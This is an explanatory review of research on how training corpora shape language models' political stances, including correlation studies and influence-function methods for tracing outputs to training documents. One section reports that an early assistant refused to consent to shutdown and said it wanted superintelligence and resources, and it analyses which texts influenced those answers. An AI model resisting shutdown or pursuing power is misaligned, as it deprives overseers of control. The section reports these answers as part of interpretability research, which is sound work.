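(supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

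In the sample from The Pile, 1,061 documents favoured more environmental protection and 313 opposed it, which gives (1,061 − 313) / (1,061 + 313), or 0.54. On law and order, 1,140 were in favour and 1,568 against, which gives −0.16.

On 200 hand-labelled documents, GPT-5.4 mini found 84% of the stances the annotators had marked, and 78% of the stances it reported were correct. These figures combine support and opposition, so they don't show whether its errors favour one side. Agreement between the annotators averaged 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it was only 0.48 on tight public finances.

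Ceron and colleagues then computed the Pearson correlation between the eight corpus scores and the eight model scores. This correlation is 1 when the two sets of scores have a perfect increasing linear relationship and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

| Model | Training text | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 base | Dolmino | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
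| Olmo 3 after fine-tuning | Dolci, fine-tuning set | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 after preference optimisation | Dolci, preference set | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | Dolci, preference set | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The average correlation is 0.88, but five of the seven rows come from one model family. Pythia's correlation is not statistically significant, which Ceron and colleagues attribute to its many invalid answers. That is plausible for a base model, since noisy answers lower a correlation. But with only eight points, a correlation has to exceed 0.71 to be significant, and Falcon's interval extends down to 0.46, so the data don't show that Falcon's result differs from Pythia's.

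### A shared lean is enough for a high correlation

Support counts as left on four issues and as right on four others, so a left-leaning corpus and a left-leaning model will both tend to have four positive scores and four negative ones, whatever the model learned from. Suppose that a model had no political detail and scored +1 on every issue where support is left and −1 on every issue where it is right. Its correlation, calculated from the published document counts, would be 0.90 with The Pile and 0.91 with RefinedWeb. Falcon, which was trained on RefinedWeb, has a correlation of only 0.88 with it.

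The correlations therefore confirm that corpus and model both lean left, but show little beyond that. A stricter test would be to flip the sign of the four right-coded issues, so that every score measures leftward lean, and check whether the model leans furthest left on the issues where the corpus does. Ceron and colleagues don't report this. They do say that law and order has the weakest stance in both the corpora and the models, which is better evidence because it concerns one issue rather than the general lean. But their counts only partly support this, because documents on migration are more evenly split than documents on law and order in The Pile and RefinedWeb.

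A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the scores. If post-training doubled the strength of all a model's stances, its correlation with any corpus would stay the same. Ceron and colleagues observe that the correlation rises only modestly, from 0.91 for the base model to 0.96 after fine-tuning, and suggest that pretraining had already produced the match. The base model's answers are better evidence for this than the correlations. Before any post-training, Olmo 3 leaned the same way as the finished assistant on most issues, so at least that part of its lean must have come from earlier text.

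### Corpora that the model never saw

If The Pile gave Pythia its politics, Pythia should match The Pile better than it matches other corpora. Ceron and colleagues don't report this comparison for any model. They do report that the four pretraining and midtraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, and RefinedWeb with The Pile at 0.997. When two sets of scores are that similar, any third set must correlate about equally with both. If a is the correlation between Falcon and RefinedWeb, and b the correlation between RefinedWeb and The Pile, then the correlation between Falcon and The Pile must lie within

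a × b ± √((1 − a²) × (1 − b²))

With a = 0.88 and b = 0.997, Falcon's correlation with The Pile is between 0.84 and 0.91, or between 0.83 and 0.92 after allowing for rounding in the published figures. Falcon therefore matches The Pile, which wasn't its training corpus, better than Pythia does. Pythia's invalid answers would weaken its match with any corpus, so that comparison is slightly biased against it. But even without the comparison, Falcon's results don't show which corpus it was trained on, because its correlation with The Pile could be slightly higher or lower than its correlation with RefinedWeb.

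Ceron and colleagues chose models with separate training data to rule out a few shared datasets as the source of the leftward skew. The separately built collections all lean left, which supports ruling this out. But the collections are so similar that the study's design can't show which one shaped which model. The researchers acknowledge in their limitations that the correlations are not causal and don't establish that changing the data would change the model's stance in proportion.

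A more informative comparison would use the issues on which the corpora differ. On open foreign policy and free-market economics, The Pile and RefinedWeb both differ significantly from Dolma 3 and Dolmino. If these corpora shaped the models' politics, Pythia and Falcon should differ from the Olmo 3 base model in the same directions. Two issues and three models would provide only weak evidence, but that evidence would concern these particular corpora rather than English-language web text in general.

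### Supreme Court cases

A model might also match its corpus because both reflect public opinion. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu et al., 2025) tested this by comparing models, corpora and survey respondents on 32 US Supreme Court cases. One case concerned whether states could ban in-person religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. The court sided with the churches, as did 54% of respondents, including 77% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats.

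Eight models answered each question 30 times, using six prompt forms. Xu and colleagues also searched five open corpora for keywords from each case and, in Dolma, found between 57 and 2,005 documents per case. Llama 3 70B then scored how strongly each document supported the court's decision, from 1 to 5. When the researchers dropped random fifths of the documents, the average scores stayed almost the same. This shows that the samples were large enough, but it doesn't show that other keywords would have given the same result.

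Two post-trained versions of the first OLMo correlated with Dolma, their pretraining corpus, at 0.63 and 0.57. Most models did not correlate significantly with the survey respondents, but Llama 3 70B correlated with Democrats at 0.48. It also correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama, a public approximation of its training data.

The two Llama correlations share a model and a set of questions, so an ordinary test for independent correlations doesn't apply. Xu and colleagues used the Williams test, which accounts for how strongly the corpus and the respondents correlate with each other. The difference between 0.53 and 0.48 was not significant. But GPT-4o and both OLMo models matched Dolma, RedPajama and the multilingual web corpus OSCAR significantly better than they matched the groups of people.

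This is stronger evidence than a correlation over eight issues, because a general left lean would also have produced a close match with Democrats. But the method may favour the corpora. A language model scored them using a statement of the court's position, and the tested models answered questions built on the same position. If language models tend to favour certain phrasings, that could raise both scores for a case without affecting the human answers. Llama 3 70B was both the labeller and one of the tested models. Its scores correlated with a human annotator's at 0.68 on 60 documents, so such a shared error is possible.

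Xu and colleagues also compare models with corpora other than those they were trained on. Six of the eight models correlated significantly with Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR, although none of the six had all three as its documented training data. GPT-4o, whose training data OpenAI hasn't disclosed, also correlated with them. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because the corpora have similar politics. The multilingual model BLOOMZ showed no significant correlation with these corpora, even though its training data included a version of OSCAR. The researchers think its training text in other languages may explain this.

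They found no significant correlation between the OLMo models' opinions and those in their post-training data. Only 15 of the 32 cases had relevant documents in the fine-tuning set, and only ten had them in the preference set. With ten cases, a correlation has to exceed 0.63 to be significant, so even one as strong as OLMo's best match with Dolma would have been borderline. The lack of a significant correlation is therefore weak evidence that post-training did not change the models' opinions.

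### Fifteen topics in C4

*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examined 15 political topics in the web corpus C4. Language models rated the documents while playing several political personas, to make the results less dependent on a single labeller's politics. The ratings showed strong progressive leanings on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion, but a fairly even balance on economic topics. In The Pile, however, Ceron and colleagues found 1,680 documents opposing free-market policies and only 611 supporting them. The two studies used different corpora, topic definitions and labelling methods, so a corpus's measured lean on economics may depend partly on the method.

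The study also compared C4 with models' answers and tested the effect of fine-tuning, concluding that political bias can pass from web text into a model. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the study, gives correlations of 0.56 for a small Llama model and 0.40 for a small Gemma model, with only the first statistically significant. It also reports that Gemma's answers matched C4's leaning on 80% of topics. These figures are second-hand, and the 80% match would be unimpressive even if correct, because C4 itself reportedly leans towards support on 80% of topics. A model that supported every proposal would therefore match it equally often.

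### Counting names instead of stances

Researchers can avoid labelling errors by studying something that a program can count directly, such as names. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, indexed 7.4 trillion tokens of Olmo's training text with infini-gram and counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products. They then gave two Olmo models pairs of these names and asked which was more popular. To turn the choices into a ranking, they used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each name a strength s such that

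probability that A beats B = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The 32-billion-parameter model's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the number of mentions, and the seven-billion-parameter model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74. When the researchers instead asked for a popularity score from 0 to 1,000, the correlations fell to 0.75 and 0.61. The form of the question changed how much a model appeared to depend on its corpus, which matters for measuring opinions too.

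The choice of names inflates these correlations. For each type, Mozafari and colleagues kept only the 200 least-mentioned and the 200 most-mentioned names from a larger pool, so a model could get a high correlation just by telling obscure names from famous ones. The larger model's correlation fell to 0.51 within the most-mentioned group and to 0.31 within the least-mentioned group. Some of that fall is due to the narrower range of counts within each group.

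Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments follow the corpus more closely than they follow real-world popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, but their published correlations don't test this. They report how mentions in the corpus correlate with page views (0.76) and with the models' judgments, but not how the judgments correlate with page views. This omission matters because fame increases both the number of mentions in a corpus and the number of people who look up a page. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that page views correlated with the probability a model gave to a name in all 22 models it tested, at 0.70 on average, although the models had different training backgrounds. A model can therefore appear to follow a particular corpus when it reflects a pattern of public attention found in many corpora.

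The rarely mentioned names provide better evidence that the corpus itself matters. Among these names, mentions had almost no correlation with page views (0.10) but still correlated with the larger model's judgments (0.31). Public attention, as measured by page views, can therefore explain little of the correlation with the model's judgments, although page views are a noisy measure of fame for obscure names. The number of mentions in the training text probably has some effect of its own.

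## How influence functions score a document

An influence function uses the trained model's gradients to estimate how much the model's stance would change without one particular document, whereas counts and correlations describe the corpus as a whole. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s and 1980s for small datasets, one of which had only 24 data points. Koh and Liang (2017) brought them to deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

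### From a document's weight to the stance score

Suppose training has found the parameters that minimise the average loss over N documents. At this minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero, so the gradients of the individual documents' losses cancel out.

If document z is given a little extra weight, ε, the quantity to minimise becomes the average loss plus ε times the loss on z. The gradient of the average loss is zero at the old parameters, so the total gradient there is now ε × ∇L(z), where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. The parameters have to shift until the total gradient is zero again.

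The size of the shift depends on the Hessian, H. This is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and it describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A small shift Δ changes the gradient of the average loss by H × Δ, so the new minimum is where

H × Δ + ε × ∇L(z) = 0

which gives

Δ = −ε × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

Multiplying by the inverse matrix H⁻¹ amounts to dividing the document's pull by the curvature. (The derivation drops one small term, the change that z's extra weight makes to the curvature itself.)

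The last step goes from the parameters to the opinion. Let g be the gradient of the stance score, meaning how fast the score changes as each parameter changes. A shift Δ changes the score by the dot product g · Δ. Dividing by ε gives the change per unit of weight:

influence of z = −g · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Each document has a weight of 1/N in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/N. The stance score then changes by about −influence / N.

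For example, suppose a model has two parameters and a stance gradient of (1, 2). The loss has a curvature of 4 along the first parameter and 1 along the second, with no interaction between them. Document A's loss gradient is (−2, −1) and document B's is (−4, 0). A negative entry means that raising that parameter would lower the loss on the document.

If we ignore curvature, both documents score 4, because A gives 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 and B gives 1 × 4 + 2 × 0. With curvature, each unit of extra weight on A shifts the parameters by (2/4, 1/1) = (0.5, 1), so A scores 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 2.5. Each unit of extra weight on B shifts them by (4/4, 0/1) = (1, 0), so B scores 1. B scores lower because it affects only the first parameter, where a change raises the loss on the other documents four times as much as an equal change to the second. With 1,000 documents, removing A would lower the stance score by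 about 2.5 / 1,000, or 0.0025.

If the curvature of A's loss is average, the exact answer is 2.5 / 999, so the approximation is very good for one document. It is worse for groups. For 200 documents identical to A, the formula predicts a fall of 200 × 0.0025 = 0.5, but the exact fall is 0.625, because the total loss curves less with only 800 documents remaining. Koh and Liang left the effect of such larger changes as an open question. It matters for opinions because they probably depend more on large groups of documents than on single ones.

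A stance score is the log probability of "agree" minus the log probability of "disagree", so a document's influence on the score is its influence on the first minus its influence on the second. A page of questionnaires that raised both log probabilities by the same amount would score zero. Researchers can average g over forty wordings, including negated ones, and score each document once against the average.

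Koh and Liang tried the method on a model that predicted hospital readmissions from the records of 20,000 diabetic patients. They removed most of the children who had not been readmitted, leaving four children in the training data, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then misclassified many children in the test data. For one of these errors, each of the four children in the training data was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

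### Positive and negative scores

Published formulas differ in sign because researchers measure different things. Koh and Liang measure how the loss on a test example changes when a training example gains weight. A helpful example lowers the loss, so its score is negative. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) estimates how the loss changes when a training example is removed, which removes the minus sign and makes a helpful example's score positive. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) also gives a positive score to examples whose removal would lower the model's confidence. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) measures the log probability of an answer, so a positive score means that the training text makes the answer more likely. The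 stance-score formula derived above follows the same convention.

### Why nobody inverts the Hessian

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with seven billion parameters, that is 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, which would take up about 100 million terabytes at two bytes each. The number of operations needed to invert the Hessian grows with the cube of the number of parameters, so a computer doing a billion billion operations per second would need about 11,000 years to invert this one.

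Researchers only need the product of the inverse and the stance gradient, not the whole inverse. In the example, this product is (1/4, 2/1), or (0.25, 2). They can then score any document with one gradient and one dot product. For A, the score is 0.25 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 2.5, as before.

Koh and Liang approximated the product in rounds, each of which takes at least as much computation as a gradient. With a step size of 0.25, the first entry in the example is correct from the start, but the second has reached only 1.92 after ten rounds, because the calculation converges slowly where the loss is nearly flat. Large networks often require thousands of rounds, which must be repeated for each new query. Later methods therefore replace the Hessian with something simpler.

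### Gradient similarity and TracIn

The simplest replacement treats the curvature as 1 in every direction, so a document's score is just the match between its gradient and the query's. A and B then tie at 4.

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which computes a similar product by following the training run. If one training step uses only document z, the parameters change by −η × ∇L(z), where η is the step size, and the stance score changes by about −η × g · ∇L(z). With a step size of 0.01, a step on A raises the score by 0.04. TracIn adds up these changes in score over the steps that used z to get its total influence, without using a Hessian.

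But the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls the assumptions of this ideal version unrealistic, because real training steps use many documents at once and carry over momentum from earlier steps. Developers also don't save the model after every step. The practical version of TracIn computes both gradients at a few saved checkpoints, multiplies them, and adds up the results, weighted by step size. This requires computing one gradient per document per checkpoint and storing the checkpoints. Another survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), warns that using only selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy.

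TracIn also counts the full immediate effect of each training step on a document towards that document's score, even if later training undoes the effect. In the OLMo experiment with invented facts, the gain from each appearance of a passage faded as training continued. TracIn would attribute that decline to the later documents, and the passage's score would not fall.

### TrackStar

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) introduced TrackStar, which restores an estimate of the curvature. TrackStar first computes a gradient for every training example and compresses it by random projection, multiplying it by a fixed random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers. The matrix is chosen so that dot products between the short lists approximate those between the full gradients. TrackStar then stores the short lists in an index.

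A single pass over the data then measures how the entries of the compressed gradients vary together. The resulting matrix replaces the Hessian, so a direction in which many examples have large gradients is treated as steep. TrackStar rescales the query's gradient and each document's gradient by this matrix, scales both to length 1 and takes their dot product.

The computation required grows in proportion to the size of the model and of the dataset. Most of it is done only once, because a new query needs only its own gradient and a comparison with the index. The largest test used a model with eight billion parameters trained on the web corpus C4, which contains 160 billion tokens in 365 million examples. Storing the full gradients at two bytes per number would take almost six million terabytes. An index of compressed gradients with 10,000 numbers each would take about seven terabytes.

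### K-FAC and EK-FAC

K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, uses the network's structure to approximate the Hessian. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has 67 million parameters, so its part of the Hessian has 4.5 quadrillion entries. K-FAC ignores interactions between layers and describes each layer with two much smaller matrices. One records how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other records how the gradients at its outputs vary together. Each entry of the large matrix is approximately the product of one entry from each small matrix. The two small matrices have 285 million entries in total, and inverting them separately gives the inverse of the approximated large matrix.

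This shortcut assumes that a layer's inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs. EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, reduces the resulting error. It takes the main directions from the two small matrices but measures the curvature along each combined direction from actual gradients. This requires storing one more number per parameter, so the total storage for the layer in the example is 5.25 times the size of the layer.

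Fitting these matrices takes a lot of compute, but researchers do it only once per model. Each new query then takes a few matrix multiplications, plus a gradient for every document they want to score. Sindlinger and colleagues skip the eigenvalue correction, which takes another pass over the training data, because in their experience it didn't clearly improve the results.

TrackStar estimates curvature from gradients on the real text. For K-FAC, Grosse and colleagues instead use gradients on next tokens sampled from the model, which makes the curvature matrix match a standard approximation of the Hessian. They warn that using the real tokens gives a matrix with less favourable properties.

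### Normalised scores

A document with an unusually large gradient can rank near the top for almost any query. Long documents tend to have large gradients, and so do texts that the model predicts badly. TrackStar therefore scales gradients to length 1 before comparing them, and Sindlinger and colleagues do the same for all the methods they test. The score is then a cosine similarity, which compares only the gradients' directions.

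| Score in the worked example | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| No curvature | 4 | 4 |
| No curvature, normalised | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| With curvature | 2.5 | 1 |
| With curvature, normalised | 0.86 | 0.24 |

Normalising breaks the tie even without curvature, because B's score of 4 came largely from the length of its gradient. Normalised scores can rank documents, but they no longer estimate the size of an effect, so 0.86 can't be converted back into the predicted fall of 0.0025. A document whose gradient was A's multiplied by ten would also score 0.86, although removing it would move the stance ten times as far.

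### Influence in a 52-billion-parameter model

Before 2023, the largest models that researchers had studied with influence functions were image models with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, applied EK-FAC to language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Computing a gradient for every training sequence would have taken as much computation as pretraining, so for most experiments they scanned at least ten million sequences of 512 tokens, or about five billion tokens, and used each training gradient for dozens of queries at once. They also tried keeping only the 10,000 sequences that best matched a query under a version of BM25, but this filter misses texts that share a theme with the query but few of its words.

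They measured influence on the log probability of a whole answer. A score of 1 would mean that one more copy of a sequence multiplies the answer's probability by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries they plotted for the largest model had a sequence above 1. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Influence was therefore far from even, yet no single sequence could explain an answer. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the answers came from the combined contributions of many examples. (They call the percentages crude, since they leave out negative influence.)

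Several queries about a model's attitudes came from conversations with an early Anthropic assistant. In one, the assistant refused to consent to being shut down, saying that it enjoyed living and learning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence was a science fiction scene in which a ship's computer called Hal seems lonely and asks the crew to stay. Another influential sequence described a man close to death in a desert. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top sequences included a history of Anglican bishops in colonial America and an article about an Israeli coalition government. Their only connection to the question was words such as "continue" and "existing".

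The other queries showed the same difference:

- Asked about its goals, the assistant had said that it wanted to become superintelligent and gather resources. For the largest model, the top text warned that a robot sent to fetch coffee might disable its own off switch. For the smallest, it was about a Minecraft server where players "gather resources, survive and defend".
- When a user proposed trading a little harm for more helpfulness, the assistant objected that this would start a "race to the bottom". For the largest model, the top text discussed how to design safe objectives for a cleaning robot. For the smallest, it was a comment about parody that contained the phrase "race to the bottom".

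The coffee example was written as a warning against machines that protect themselves, but it apparently made a model more likely to claim self-protection as a goal. A document can therefore push a model toward the view it argues against. Tracing political opinions requires reading the documents as well as computing their influence scores, and counting the documents on each side can't replace those scores.

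Grosse and colleagues think these results support the idea that the assistant was imitating texts about AI rather than planning for itself. They call the evidence against planning weak, because the influence of a more complex ability could be spread over too many sequences to detect. The answers came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant, while the scores came from smaller models without fine-tuning. The scores show at most which texts made such an answer available, not why the assistant chose it. The researchers also set aside sequences whose influence rested on only a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They don't know whether such sequences were errors or real influences, so the published examples may look more sensible than the full results.

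Word order had a large effect on the scores. For the query "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", an invented fact, training sentences had high influence if the name came last, but almost all of it disappeared if the name came first, except what came from the name itself. For a stance query, an essay that opens with "I agree" and only then describes the policy could similarly score lower than one that puts the policy first, even if they make the same argument. Grosse and colleagues add that this is a finding about influence functions, and that a full training run might still connect the two orders.

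### Cheaper methods since 2023

Grosse and colleagues left out the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, and studied only pretrained models. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends EK-FAC to models that were pretrained and then fine-tuned. On a tiny model with about 1.6 million parameters, including the attention layers raised the accuracy score from 0.52 to 0.61 and added less than two minutes to a 70-minute setup.

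Other methods reduce the size of the gradients. LESS computes them only for adapters, small sets of extra parameters that developers can train in place of the whole model. LoGra compresses each layer's gradients with small auxiliary layers, and LoRIF cuts the storage further. These methods still need a gradient for every document.

*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) computes adapter gradients for only a small sample of documents and queries, then trains a text encoder with 68 million parameters to predict the resulting similarity scores from the text alone. The encoder turns each document into 512 numbers. In scoring examples from Dolci, Olmo 3's post-training collection, the encoder was 18 times faster than LoGra on a Qwen 3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and 35 times faster on one with four billion. In a search for toxic training examples, it came close to LESS in accuracy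 and took about six minutes, including setup, compared with 80 minutes for LESS.

Influcoder leaves out the Hessian, so it approximates the normalised score without curvature. In the worked example, a perfect encoder would return 0.80 and 0.45, not 2.5 and 1. Kachler and colleagues also report that its performance drops significantly on kinds of text absent from its training data, so a researcher would have to train it on political text before using it to trace political opinions. AirRep, an earlier encoder, learns from the measured losses of thousands of small training runs, which brings it closer to counterfactual influence but requires running them all.

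### What the formula estimates in a trained network

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the average loss, but developers usually stop earlier to save money and avoid overfitting. The gradients from the documents then don't sum to zero, and the first step of the derivation fails. The formula also requires the Hessian to be positive definite, so the loss must curve upwards in every direction. In neural networks, the loss is almost flat in some directions and curves downwards in others.

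Either problem can badly distort a score. If the second parameter in the worked example had a curvature of 0.001 instead of 1, A's score would rise from 2.5 to 2,000.5. With a curvature of −1, A's score would be −1.5, as though the document had pushed the stance the other way.

Researchers usually replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton approximation, which never has negative curvature, and add a constant, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. Grosse and colleagues set the damping to a tenth of a layer's average curvature. In the example that would be 0.25, which lowers A's score from 2.5 to 2.07 and B's from 1 to 0.94. These changes make the scores stable, but the scores no longer estimate the leave-one-out effect.

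Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what the repaired formula estimates. They compared influence estimates with the results of leave-one-out retraining and divided the discrepancy into five sources of error. The estimates matched retraining well for linear models but often poorly for neural networks. However, they were often a good approximation of a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function. Computing it involves starting from the trained model and adjusting the parameters to raise or lower the loss on a single document, with penalties for changing the model's predictions on the training data and for moving the parameters far from their starting values.

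An influence score estimates how the finished model would change if it were adjusted slightly to fit a document more or less closely. The leave-one-out effect is how the model would differ if it had been trained without the document. Suppose that a model learned what a minimum wage is from economics textbooks, and that thousands of later opinion pieces built on that knowledge. Training without the textbooks might change what the model learned from the opinion pieces, but a small adjustment to the finished model can't reveal this.

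*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) reports experiments in which influence predictions lost accuracy as training on the altered loss continued, so the predictions describe only a short period of fine-tuning.

How much the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining matters depends on the purpose. Bae and colleagues argue that the estimates remain useful for finding influential or mislabelled examples, which requires only a good ranking. Claiming that a model would hold a different opinion without a document requires more than a ranking. The main validation by Grosse and colleagues doesn't provide that evidence, because it compared EK-FAC with the proximal Bregman response function, not with retraining. Sindlinger and colleagues also point out that the leave-one-out effect is an unreliable target because it is very sensitive to random variation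 between training runs. Methods such as MAGIC, which follow a document's effect through the whole training run, may match retraining more closely but are hard to scale to many queries.

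## Whether influence scores find the right documents

To check an influence method, researchers need a behavior whose source in the training text they already know. Sindlinger and colleagues created such cases by removing texts from a corpus and retraining. They describe their study as the first controlled test of this kind in pretraining. The study covers grammar and facts but not opinions.

### Removing a construction and searching for it

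The researchers split a corpus into sentences that contain a certain grammatical construction and sentences that don't. They trained one model on the whole corpus and another, with the same random starting values, on only the sentences without the construction. If the full model preferred a correct test sentence to an incorrect one and the filtered model didn't, they took the removed sentences to be the source of that preference. They then scored training sentences for their influence on the preference and measured precision as the share of the top ten that contained the construction.

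They trained models on 68 million, 130 million, 1.3 billion and 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. Even the largest model has only 356 million parameters. For each construction, they scored a sample of five million sentences with gradient similarity (which ignores curvature), TrackStar and K-FAC, and used BM25 as a baseline. The four constructions were:

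- Reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself" (not "herself").
- Negative polarity items, such as "anymore", which normally need a negation: "I'm not playing anymore", but not "I'm playing anymore".
- Quantifiers after "there": "There are few cars", but not "There are all cars".
- Wh-islands, which restrict word order in questions: "Which girls ran?", but not "Which ran girls?"

The table gives the results for the largest model. Accuracy is how often a model preferred the correct sentence, and guessing would give 50%.

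| Construction | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, filtered model | Precision, gradient similarity | Precision, TrackStar | Precision, K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Wh-islands | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexive pronouns | 75.0% | 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

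K-FAC was the best influence method on all four grammatical phenomena, but about seven of its top ten sentences for a reflexive query contained no reflexive pronoun. BM25 scored 100% on reflexives, about the same as K-FAC on wh-islands, and lower than K-FAC on the other two. Its score on reflexives was perfect because the two test sentences differ only in the pronoun, so BM25 retrieves sentences with that pronoun, and the filter counts every such sentence as a hit.

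Many of the other top sentences were related to the query. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". But Sindlinger and colleagues identified these partial cues by their form and didn't retrain without them, so their effect is plausible but untested. The hits stayed close to the wording of the query. For reflexives, 96% of K-FAC's hits contained the same pronoun as the test sentence.

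### Errors in the test cases

Some of the low precision may come from the test cases. For reflexives, the full model was right and the filtered model wrong on 354 pairs of sentences, but the reverse was true on another 103. If random differences between two training runs flip answers equally often in both directions, about a hundred of the 354 cases are accidents that the removed sentences didn't cause. Precision was highest for quantifiers after "there", where only the full model was right on 69 pairs and only the filtered model was right on one.

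The results also depend on how the researchers compare sentences. When they divided each sentence's log probability by its length, K-FAC's precision on reflexives rose from 30.3% to 46.2%, while its precision on polarity items, measured on only eight test cases, fell from 50.9% to 27.5%. The filter for wh-islands was also unreliable. In a hand-checked sample, 38% of the sentences it selected were not real examples, and it missed 38% of the real ones.

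The scores could also have high precision because they pick out sentences that resemble the query, whether or not the model learned from them. To check this, Sindlinger and colleagues compared precision on queries that the full model had learned from the removed sentences with precision on queries that it hadn't. If the scores identify the sentences the model learned from, precision should be higher for the first group. It almost always was, but the difference was small for reflexives and wh-islands, so the scores for those two constructions may largely reflect resemblance.

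### Facts are harder to trace

The factual test used a benchmark of 7,731 facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. Common Corpus supports few of them, so the researchers also trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They kept only facts whose two names appear together in at least ten training sentences, which left 601 for Common Corpus and 3,221 for Wikipedia. For each remaining fact that the full model knew, they removed every sentence containing both names. They also removed sentences containing just one of the names if that name had fewer than 30,000 mentions.

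Even this thorough removal had little effect, lowering the Wikipedia model's accuracy from 20.5% to 17.3%. The filtered model lost 261 facts and gained 158. Sindlinger and colleagues think the gains came from removing competing answers. Without "Warsaw" in the corpus, for instance, the model can correctly name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. If the gains were random, more than half of the 261 losses could be random as well.

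Precision was at most 35% for the Common Corpus model and 26% for the Wikipedia model, with TrackStar slightly ahead of K-FAC. This is far better than chance, since only a tiny share of the sentences mention both names. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences contained only one of the two names, and 19% contained both. Of the same sentences, 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to scaling all gradients to length 1, which gives heavy weight to a single name in a very short text. In a search for the source of an opinion, the same scaling could rank headlines and slogans above long arguments.

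Earlier studies also found that influence scores often miss texts that state a fact. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* tested TrackStar on 5,415 facts, searching 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts. On average, 2.5 of these sentences stated each fact. TrackStar was better at finding them than earlier gradient methods, but worse than BM25.

The same paper shows why small tests can mislead. Each method's score is its mean reciprocal rank, the average across queries of 1 divided by the position of the first correct sentence, so a method that always ranked its first correct sentence second would score 0.5. TRAK, an older gradient method, scored 0.401 when it chose among about 300 wrong sentences per query, but 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences. According to the paper, most of this poor performance comes from how TRAK computes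 its gradients and from the fact that it doesn't scale them to the same length.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ranked five million pretraining documents by influence for two models made by Cohere. For 40 factual questions, they looked for the answer in the 500 most influential documents and found it for 55% with the seven-billion-parameter model and 30% with the 35-billion-parameter model. These shares may understate how well the method works. The five million documents were only a sample of the training data, so the best source for a fact may have been missing. The researchers also chose the questions so that each model got half of them wrong, and a document containing the right answer need not have contributed to a model's wrong answer.

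### Influential texts that don't state the fact

One reply to these results is that a text can teach a fact without stating it. To test this, the TrackStar researchers trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved text and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. TrackStar's selections had more effect than BM25's. Many of TrackStar's selections didn't state the fact but reinforced a common name or the kind of answer that a certain type of question calls for. In larger models and after longer training, more of the influential texts stated the fact.

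The one-step test favours gradient methods because the effect of a single step on a text is close to what those methods calculate. The test also doesn't show that a model trained without the text would get the answer wrong. Ruis and colleagues provide better evidence of this, but only for fine-tuning. They removed documents from a model's fine-tuning data according to their influence scores, retrained the model and tested it on reasoning and reading comprehension. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random or by gradient similarity.

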